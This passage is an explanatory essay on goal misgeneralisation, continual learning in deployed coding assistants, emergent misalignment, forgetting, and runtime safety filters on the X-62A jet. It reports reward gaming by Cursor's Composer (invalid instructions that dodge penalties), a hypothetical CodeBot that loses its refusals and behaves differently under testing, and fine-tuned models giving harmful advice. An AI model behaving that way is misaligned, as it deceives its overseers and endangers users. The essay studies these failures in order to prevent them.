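| Failure | Behaviour | Score on the training reward | Example |
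|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Aimless or stuck | Low | The sphere agent gets stuck when its view is upside down |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competent | Low | The sphere agent follows a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order |
| Wrongly specified reward | Competent | High | Language models become better at convincing people but no better at being correct |

A wrong reward and a wrong goal can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

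Real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so it may have learned the wrong goal of answering every question informatively. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have been wrong because they favoured such advice. One could also argue that the model lacked the skill to recognise an unfamiliar kind of harmful request.

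The raters' scores for similar answers would help show whether the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that these scores were inconsistent. If a few examples were enough to make the model decline, it probably didn't lack the skill. The diagnosis matters because clearer instructions for raters would correct a wrong reward but might not teach a missing skill.

### When the data fit both goals

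A small calculation shows why CoinRun's training levels could not teach the intended goal. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about what earns the reward, "reach the end" (E) and "reach the coin" (C). By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are

P(E | data) / P(C | data) = [P(data | E) / P(data | C)] × [P(E) / P(C)]

If the coin always lies at the end, both hypotheses predict every observation equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1. A learner that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "reach the end" still has those odds after 100,000 levels, so its prior alone determines which hypothesis it favours.

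Now suppose the learner reaches the end of one level without touching the coin and gets no reward. To allow for noise, let each hypothesis predict the reward correctly 99% of the time. This observation multiplies the odds against "reach the coin" by 0.01/0.99, raising its probability from 10% to 92%. A stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the coin, one such level raises the probability to only 9%, and a second raises it to 91%.

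An agent that learns from fewer levels is more likely never to see one that separates the two goals. If 2% of levels do, an agent that sees 50 levels has a 36% chance of seeing none of them, while one that sees 200 has a 2% chance. A sample-efficient agent may master the game before it sees such a level. The strong prior that lets it learn quickly, as in the earlier bound on examples, then also determines its goal.

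Neural networks do not update as efficiently as this ideal learner. The 2% of levels that helped in CoinRun amounted to about 2,000 levels, not one or two. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the reward came from opening chests, but the agent learned to collect keys, including ones it did not need.

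### How better adaptation could do more harm

The argument that adaptation makes a wrong goal more dangerous has five steps:

1. Training data often fit more than one goal, as in CoinRun.
2. Training can then produce an agent with the wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that this is possible when two goals have the same best policies in every training situation and training may return any capable agent that does well there.
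3. After deployment, the agent meets situations in which the goals require different actions.
4. An agent that adapts better stays competent in more of these situations.
5. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal does more harm than aimless behaviour.

An agent with a wrong goal therefore does more harm the better it adapts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of the world. If its estimate of what is rewarding is biased, a more accurate model helps it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

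The proof behind step 2 shows that a wrong goal is possible, but not how often one arises. Step 5 also depends on the goal. The CoinRun agent does no damage by running past a coin, but the sphere agent did far worse than random movement when it followed the misleading partner, because it lost reward for every wrong sphere.

Step 4 assumes that the agent adapts its means but not its goal. The sphere agent could observe its past rewards and in principle could have noticed that following the partner was a mistake, but it kept following. The argument would not apply to an agent that used such evidence to revise its goal, so the main question is which parts of its behaviour an agent can change by adapting.

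Expected harm is roughly the probability of a wrong goal, times the probability that the agent stays competent, times the damage it then does. If better adaptation raises the probability of competence from 30% to 90%, expected harm triples unless a wrong goal becomes less likely or less damaging.

### Better priors and quick corrections

Large pretrained models can still pursue the wrong goal, although having learned a lot about what people want plausibly makes them less likely to confuse a coin with the end of a level. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values, in which it had to ask for each value before answering. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it often asked what 6 was, although its instructions were to answer once all the values were known. Pretraining had not ruled out the goal of asking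 at least one question first.

Gopher is an old model and this mistake is harmless, so the example is weak evidence of how often current models go wrong. Later training can also undo a good prior. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation alongside cases in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject made it misbehave broadly.

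Another objection is that people can correct a sample-efficient agent with a few examples, and Armstrong and colleagues' results support this. Their program explored 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information, and produced two candidate goals. A person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the coin. After 100,000 further training steps, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. However, the company that ran the experiment was testing its own proprietary method, and a single choice was enough only because the program had already reduced the possible goals to two.

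Someone must also notice that the agent needs correcting. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure what to do. It mostly asked after reaching the wall at the end, when it had already missed the coin, and asking at random times worked better. Further tests suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin, so moving the coin would not make it unsure. This raises the question of whether even the CoinRun failure is partly a loss of skill by Shah and colleagues' definition, although the small amount of retraining that Armstrong and colleagues needed suggests otherwise.

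People can check an agent's intermediate steps as well as its results. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agents based on language models, notes that the evidence for checking steps comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that these checks detect a wrong objective over a long task.

Corrections can also come too late. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that never stopped learning and earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees in most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. When trees could die out permanently, the agent cut them all down and could not recover. Quick correction therefore answers the argument only where mistakes are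 reversible.

### Training on levels chosen by regret

If nobody knows which levels will expose a wrong goal, a program can search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse that must find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so the agent can easily learn the wrong goal of going to that corner.

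Standard training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the mazes and elsewhere in the rest. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 when the cheese is there and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.99. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may end with this policy.

*Regret* is the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent actually earns. In *minimax-regret* training, an opponent picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to make that highest regret as low as possible:

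minimise over policies π: max over levels θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)]

As before, V* is the best possible value and V is the policy's own value. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the opponent would choose only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, where regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best on this measure is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels, including a mix in which the two goals always conflict.

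They then tested practical versions in three simulated worlds. Standard training produced the wrong goal unless enough levels separated the goals, about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the cheese maze, every regret-based method already worked at 1%. The most flexible method, ACCEL, edits levels as well as replaying them. When it could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three worlds even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals.

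Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires the best possible policy, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains. The practical substitute was the highest reward the agent had earned in a level minus its current reward. In a world with keys and chests, the agent seldom earned a high reward by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimate was misleading and ACCEL did worse than standard training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimates miss challenging levels, especially in large environments, and proposes an estimate that finds them better.

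The method also requires that the opponent can reach or create levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. A simulator that can't move the cheese will never expose the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding levels that separate the goals. If so, protection could improve along with the agent's skill, but their experiments in small worlds do not test this.

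### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

Even an agent with an unintended goal may be predictable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy written as a decision tree, which people can read. The agent trained in a grid where the goal never moved, and its tree showed a rule that worked only for that layout. Tests confirmed that the agent got stuck when the goal or the obstacles moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck is closer to a loss of skill.

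In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goal from its training history. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, and in some cases then a different object. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. Using a single score per object, they could predict which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had not required this.

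Their model gives each feature a value and assumes that training raises the values of the current target's features until the target is attractive enough. Suppose all values start at 0, the required total is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then worth 2, so further training on red rings adds 1 to red and 1 to ring. Cross still has a value of 2, while ring has only 1. When the agent then reaches either a blue cross or a blue ring, it chooses the cross about 73% of the time, even though rings were its latest target.

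The real agents showed the same persistence of early goals. If this extends to language models, both good and bad goals from early training could survive later stages. The evidence so far comes from small mazes, one kind of network and a single training run for each sequence of targets. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A forecast fitted to one set-up may therefore fail in another.

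## Software assistants that keep learning after release

Brown and Young could forecast their agents' choices from a complete training history. But an assistant that keeps learning from its users never has a complete history, and its developers don't choose what it learns next.

For most assistants built on large language models, the developer trains the model, freezes its weights, tests it and then releases it, so the test results stay valid until the next version. If the weights change with use, the results apply only to the assistant as it was on the day of release.

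### How an evaluation goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with attacking known software weaknesses, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

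Over the next six months, security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Nobody intended this, but the description "limited help" is no longer accurate.

CodeBot's refusals may weaken too. Some users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them have a good reason for asking. If updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns to give in when they object. Suppose 98% of those who object are legitimate, a satisfied user scores 1 and a refusal scores 0. Refusing would be the better policy only if helping one of the other 2% scored below −49. User feedback contains no such penalty, because a criminal who gets working malware is also satisfied, and the victims don't rate the answer.

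Testing more often may not solve the problem. CodeBot might learn to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and handle them more carefully than ordinary requests. It could also learn from the tests, although testers can prevent that by testing a copy with learning switched off.

This is a hypothetical scenario that nobody has measured in a real CodeBot. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative itself wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models.

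### Training on live feedback at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already trains models on feedback from people who are using them. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how it does this for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, its expected reward is

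0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. Training estimates how to change the weights θ from

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, π is the probability that the model makes it, and R is the reward. The update makes well-rewarded suggestions more likely. The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model being updated. After each update, the old feedback applies only to the previous model, as do old safety tests, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect more feedback.

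In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. The company made all the measurements itself:

| | Tab | Composer 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one cycle | 1.5–2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Reported gains | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate | Edits that stay in the code up 2.28%, dissatisfied replies down 3.13%, delay down 10.3% |

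If Tab's 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. In that case, the higher acceptance rate came almost entirely from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. The Composer figures come from A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Cursor published no sample sizes or error margins, so outsiders can't tell how precise the small gains are.

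Each Composer version's weights stay fixed until the next version replaces it. Cursor tests every new version for significant losses of performance before releasing it. But at one version every five hours, a model would be 67 versions out of date by the time a two-week safety evaluation of it finished.

Short tests can also miss slow changes. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and each update raises this by 0.05 percentage points. A test with 1,000 requests has a typical error of about 0.3 points, so a comparison with the previous version would show nothing unusual. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the rate would be 6%, and a comparison with the first version would reveal the change.

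### Rewards that the model exploited

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer twice learned to exploit its reward. In one case, the exploit involved the instructions Composer issues to read files or run commands, which must follow a set format. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid instruction, so Composer learned to issue invalid instructions on tasks it would probably fail. For example, if success is worth 1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while an invalid instruction removes the example and avoids the penalty. Cursor corrected this by counting examples with invalid instructions as bad examples.

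Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of replies containing edits was falling, and changed the reward. Without that change, the share would have fallen steeply. Tab's reward deliberately includes the same incentive, because a suggestion tool should often suggest nothing.

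Such behaviour can also arise without live feedback. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor found reward exploitation in a later model and traced it to artificial training tasks. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users, who complain when their work doesn't get done. That is plausible for faults that users notice, but an edit with a hidden security hole can stay in the code for months, and a reward based on how long edits survive would count it as a success.

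### How a narrow update can change behaviour widely

If feedback did favour insecure code, the harm might extend beyond code. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) only on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash.

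Later experiments reproduced the effect with other data, but not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, from May 2026, gives results for 12 open models trained on insecure code, nearly all of them twice. Two large models, with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters, became more misaligned consistently. Three others did so in only one of the two runs, and seven did so in neither. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the effect fell by 52.5% on average when researchers changed the format of the training prompts but kept their content.

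In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment using financial advice. They had 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the risky ones. To measure the result, they asked only eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model score the 400 answers. As in most such studies, an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

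Domingues and colleagues tested 8 models and 13 training sets with 3,202 questions on 8 kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out questions on the subject of the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will give more of it. For 12 of the training sets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. The bad answers therefore caused the misalignment, not the subject or the extra training alone.

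There are several competing explanations for emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to misaligned characters, and one "toxic" pattern affected the misbehaviour most. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied such patterns in four open models. Strengthening individual patterns caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and the researchers could also bring misaligned models back to near their original rates of misalignment. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

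Another explanation is that the model learns the intent implied by the data. In CoinRun, the training levels fitted two goals equally well. Similarly, examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and the model's prior may favour the broader description. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so nobody has yet compared them fairly.

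These experiments each trained a model once, on data deliberately chosen to be bad. Ordinary feedback covers a mixture of subjects and comes mostly from well-meaning users, so it may not have the same effect. Still, the results show that testing an assistant only on the subject of its latest update could miss the most serious change.

### Forgetting earlier training

An update can also damage what a model already knows. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and a model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Let the output be

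y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and start with both weights at 1. The model has learned an old task, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. In a new task, the input (1, 0) should give 0, but the model gives 1. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ alone. The new task is now correct, but the old input gives 1 where it should give 2.

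The model could have solved both tasks exactly with the weights 0 and 2. Training on the new task alone created no pressure to raise w₂, but mixing in the old example would have.

In a language model, the old task might be refusing dangerous requests. The same network stores the model's skills and its safety training, so updates meant for one can change the other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. Developers could therefore mix safety examples into every update.

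Other remedies slow learning down. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) notes that adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train in place of the whole model, learn less than full fine-tuning but forget less. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods and found that none worked well in every situation. Prompt-based methods adapted to new tasks quickly but overwrote earlier abilities. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, preserved existing knowledge well but made new information harder to learn.

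An assistant that keeps learning after release can become less safe even if its weights are frozen. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested coding agents that stored past experience in a memory. With one large model, the refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% after the memory built up, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

### Testing the path instead of the starting point

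Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study the whole course of an assistant's behaviour. They describe an assistant by its *state* z, which includes its weights, memories and past conversations. Unless the assistant is frozen, its state changes after each exchange according to the user's input, the assistant's output and the feedback. The answer to a new question x comes from the distribution p(· | z, x), so two users can ask the same question and get different answers.

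A *behavioural profile* summarises the assistant's state, which contains far too many numbers to interpret. The profile covers what the assistant can do, such as planning or helping with chemistry, and what it tends to do, such as refusing or telling the truth. It needs several dimensions because, as Domingues and colleagues found, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes models trained on medical advice with a controlled share of harmful answers. The resulting change affected only some dimensions, so a single overall score would have missed it.

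The proposed evaluation has two parts. Before release, evaluators run many copies of the assistant through long series of sessions in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment. The inputs can come from a script, simulated users or the assistant's own choices. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause each copy's learning and measure its profile. They use these measurements to record which behaviours the assistant can develop and how often it develops them.

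After release, a *predictive monitor* forecasts how each copy's behavior will change. It learns from the sandbox records, which list a state, the experiences that followed, and the profile that the evaluators later measured. A good monitor would also report how uncertain its forecasts are. It might warn, early enough for someone to intervene, that another month of the same conversations would probably weaken CodeBot's refusals.

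The sandbox depends on simulating users realistically, which Cursor's experience suggests is hard. Jackson and colleagues give this difficulty as their main reason for training on real users. A monitor trained on simulated users could therefore be least reliable when people behave unexpectedly.

### Chaos and hidden destinations

Even perfect simulated users might not be enough to forecast an assistant's behavior far ahead. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw an analogy with weather, which is a chaotic system. In such a system, a small difference δ between two starting states grows roughly as δe^(λt), where t is time and λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is positive. If differences between two copies of an assistant doubled with every session, a difference of one part in a million would reach full size after about 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend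 the forecast by only about 10 sessions.

A system may also have several *attractors*, regions of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. An assistant that saves a bad habit in its memory might keep retrieving it and so strengthen it. If every sandbox run starts near a harmless attractor, none will reveal a harmful one elsewhere. If 0.1% of ordinary user histories lead to harmful behaviour, a thousand sandbox runs would have a 37% chance of missing it, but it would affect about a thousand users in a million. Someone looking for the harmful region could reach it more often.

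Evaluators can demonstrate chaos with two diverging runs and reveal a new attractor with one, but they would need to know every possible state to show that neither problem exists. Nobody knows how common these problems are in real assistants, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start with existing systems that have memories, and developers to choose designs that are easier to forecast.

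Developers could use a *contractive* update rule, which brings different states of the assistant closer together. If each session halved the difference between two copies that receive the same inputs, less than 0.1% of the difference would remain after ten sessions. The assistant's behaviour would be much easier to forecast, but old lessons, including useful ones, would fade as quickly as the difference does. Developers could also limit how much experience an assistant accumulates, or stop its learning when the monitor's confidence falls.

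Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing filters on inputs and outputs are not enough, because they can miss newly learned behaviour or detect it too late. This is convincing for subtle changes, but a filter that recognises malware would still work whatever CodeBot had learned. Evaluators can reasonably test a robot with one job after every update, as researchers do with agents that learn a series of narrow tasks, but a general assistant has too many tasks for this.

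Sceptics might also say that no general-purpose assistant can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true and argue that only experiments can settle it. Their proposal is a sensible research programme, but it gives no evidence yet that anyone can forecast an assistant's behaviour far enough ahead to keep it safe.

### How continued learning can improve safety

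An assistant that stops learning at release has faults too. If CodeBot's training ends in January, it won't cover a software library released in March, and CodeBot can repeat a mistake that the same team has corrected a hundred times. When the mistake is a security hole, an assistant that learns from the correction is safer. Learning local rules can also make an assistant safer, for instance when a hospital's programmers teach it which records must never leave their network.

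Learning after release also lets developers repair faults quickly. Suppose one in 10,000 requests triggers a harmful fault in a model that, like Tab, handles 400 million requests a day. The fault would occur about 8,300 times in the five hours of a Composer cycle, but 3.6 million times if users had to wait 90 days for a new version. Cursor's corrections to its reward show that developers can respond to faults they have found. But an update that introduces such a fault and passes its tests would reach every user within hours.

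Training an assistant on one of its failures might be a more robust fix than adding another instruction to its prompt. But a method that teaches new skills well may not teach safe behaviour as well. An assistant may learn the correction for one kind of request and still fail on a similar one.

A memory of past work can also make oversight easier. If the assistant keeps its notes in plain language, a monitor can read what it has learned as well as what it does. An assistant that remembers its earlier actions could also explain them better, provided it reports them honestly. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that learns only through memory, with its weights frozen. It receives feedback only after each task. The weakest form is a single yes or no on whether the final result was correct, which is about as much information as a customer gives by confirming that a problem is solved.

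### Undoing what an assistant has learned

The case for quick repair is strongest when people can undo a bad lesson. As with any adaptive system, the place of storage matters, but so do the records that people kept:

| Harmful change | Remedy | What else people lose | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry in memory | Delete the entry | Usually little | Later notes based on it |
| Weight updates, with earlier versions saved | Restore a saved version | Everything learned since then | Memory files and finished work |
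| A weight change that nobody can trace | Train on corrective examples | Possibly other skills | The fault, in situations nobody tests |

Deleting a stored note is simple once someone has found it. If CodeBot stored the note "this user is a security professional", an engineer can remove it and check whether CodeBot refuses again. But CodeBot may have written other notes while relying on that one, and those need checking too.

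Restoring a saved version of the assistant brings back exactly the weights that testers examined, but choosing which version to restore can be difficult. An assistant updated every five hours goes through 432 versions in 90 days. If a fault persisted once it appeared, engineers could find the first faulty version in about nine tests by testing the middle version, discarding half the range and repeating. They could then restore the version before it and, if they had a record of the training data, repeat the later updates without the harmful examples.

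Without saved versions, engineers have to train the fault away, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Wang and colleagues restored alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. Rao and colleagues at first needed only 40, and their repaired model resisted a second round of risky advice. Then they noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

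A repair may also hide a model's misalignment without removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some repaired models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Passing the test that exposed the original fault is therefore not enough reason to approve a retrained model.

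## The X-62A aircraft and other ways to keep a guarantee while a policy changes

A developer who discovers a bad update to an assistant can restore an earlier version, but by then people have already used the faulty one. That would be too late in a fighter jet, so engineers who fly learned policies add a separate safeguard that works the same way after every update. Other researchers restrict the updates themselves so that no permitted change can make a safe policy unsafe.

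### Learned policies in a fighter jet

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. An AI agent can fly it while a safety pilot on board stays ready to take over. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that agents flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some practised dogfights, or close-range air combat, for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Others, from the laboratory's own programme, practised longer-range combat.

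All the opponents on these flights were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems, although some results differed from those in simulation.

The ACE agents were not sample-efficient. They taught themselves to fight in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But their software changed quickly once flying began. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* says engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the aircraft overnight and flew it again the next morning. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. These flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

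In September 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from colliding. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The results of the fights are classified. The programme's manager told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to show that such agents can be tested safely.

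This record is weak evidence of how reliable the agents were. Even 21 flights without a pilot intervening would be consistent with a need to intervene on up to 13% of flights. The software also kept changing, so the flights tested a series of different agents. Kohler's statement covers only the pilots' switch, but the aircraft can also disengage an agent automatically.

More recent flights have tested other skills. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that an agent evaded a simulated missile in late 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* says that students flew these agents at over 100 test points and that engineers could develop and test an update within hours.

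In April 2026, an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. The company helped run the tests. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

### How the aircraft takes control back

The X-62A relies on what its engineers call *safety trips*. The Air Current reports that the trips monitor more than 200 limits and date from the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. On flight 3-65 of the X-15, by contrast, Adams had to remember to disengage the adaptive controller himself.

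This is an example of *runtime assurance*, in which a separate system supervises a controller that nobody has verified. In its general form, it works as follows:

1. The unverified controller, such as a newly trained network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts whether a backup controller could still keep the machine within its limits after that action.
3. If it could, the machine carries out the proposed action.
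4. If it could not, the backup takes over. Engineers have verified the backup in advance, and it is usually much simpler than the network.
5. A switching rule determines when the unverified controller may have control again. On the X-62A, the safety pilot has control after a trip.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, a well-known design of this kind. The monitor must act before the machine reaches a limit. An aircraft one metre above a mountainside is still within its altitude limit, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft in *recoverable* states, from which the backup can still avoid every violation.

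The engineers left the trips unchanged when they upgraded the X-62A for machine learning, so evidence about the trips could accumulate over more than two decades, even though an agent might last only a day. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described the agents to The Air Current as "completely unproven robots", but he rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes the fast pace of testing to the trips. Because the trips work the same way for every agent, engineers could fly a new agent within hours.

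### The smallest safe correction

A complete switch to the backup can be abrupt, and it may ruin a manoeuvre that needed only a slight change. A *safety filter* corrects the proposed action instead. If the policy proposes an action a₀, a common type of filter solves

minimise ‖a − a₀‖² over all actions a that leave the machine in a recoverable state

If the proposed action a₀ leaves the machine recoverable, the filter doesn't change it. The shield in the Latent Q-Barrier method also checks each proposed action, but it uses learned critics to predict harm, while this filter uses a model of how the machine moves.

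Consider a car approaching a wall at speed v. If its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second, it needs a distance of

d = v²/(2b)

to stop. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², this is 40 m. Suppose the wall is 42.5 m away, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The car would travel 2.0 m, reach 20.2 m/s and then need 40.8 m to stop, or 42.8 m in total. The filter therefore reduces the acceleration to about 1.2 m/s², which leaves just enough room. At the next step, the only permitted action is to brake fully.

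The calculation depends only on the car's speed, its distance to the wall and how well it brakes, so the car would still stop in time if engineers replaced the whole policy network.

On a wet road, the same brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s², so it needs about 67 m to stop. A filter built on the dry figure starts full braking 40 m from the wall, and the car hits it at 12.6 m/s. This can happen even if the policy is exactly the one that engineers tested on a dry road and the filter works as designed, because the filter's model still assumes dry-road braking.

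Engineers could design the filter using the wet-road figure. On a dry road it would then intervene up to 27 m too early, and a driver who can see only 40 m ahead would have to stay below 15.5 m/s. Engineers could also let the filter estimate the road's grip during the drive. This would recover some of the lost performance, but the filter would then be an adaptive system too, and an estimate that was too high would cause the same crash.

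### A filter on the X-62A

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter called Guardrails on five X-62A flights in September 2024. A human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The proof holds for any commands, so the pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a badly trained agent, though an agent might issue commands in patterns that no human would produce.

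Finding the smallest correction at every moment can take a lot of computing for an aircraft, so Guardrails uses a simpler rule. It simulates what would happen if the backup took over now, and records the smallest margin h by which the aircraft would stay within its limits. It then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here β determines how sharply control passes to the backup. If the margin h is measured in seconds and β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at 3 seconds, 37% at 1 second and all of it at zero.

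The backup manoeuvre is a level 180° turn. Its radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the aircraft's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60°, the radius is about 2.4 km. A jet flying straight at a forbidden area must begin its turn at least that far away, so the radius plays the same role as the car's braking distance.

The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden area, even when the pilot steered towards it for half a minute. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points. But the measured load exceeded one of the limits, 4 g (four times the force of normal gravity), by fractions of a g. The filter had limited only the *commanded* load. In its model, the real load approaches the command smoothly and never passes it, but the real aircraft briefly overshot.

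These overshoots are a small-scale example of the wet-road failure. They did no harm here, and Singletary and colleagues suggest that either an extra margin or a more accurate model would remove them. Their claim that Guardrails satisfied the limits in every test is true only if one ignores the overshoots.

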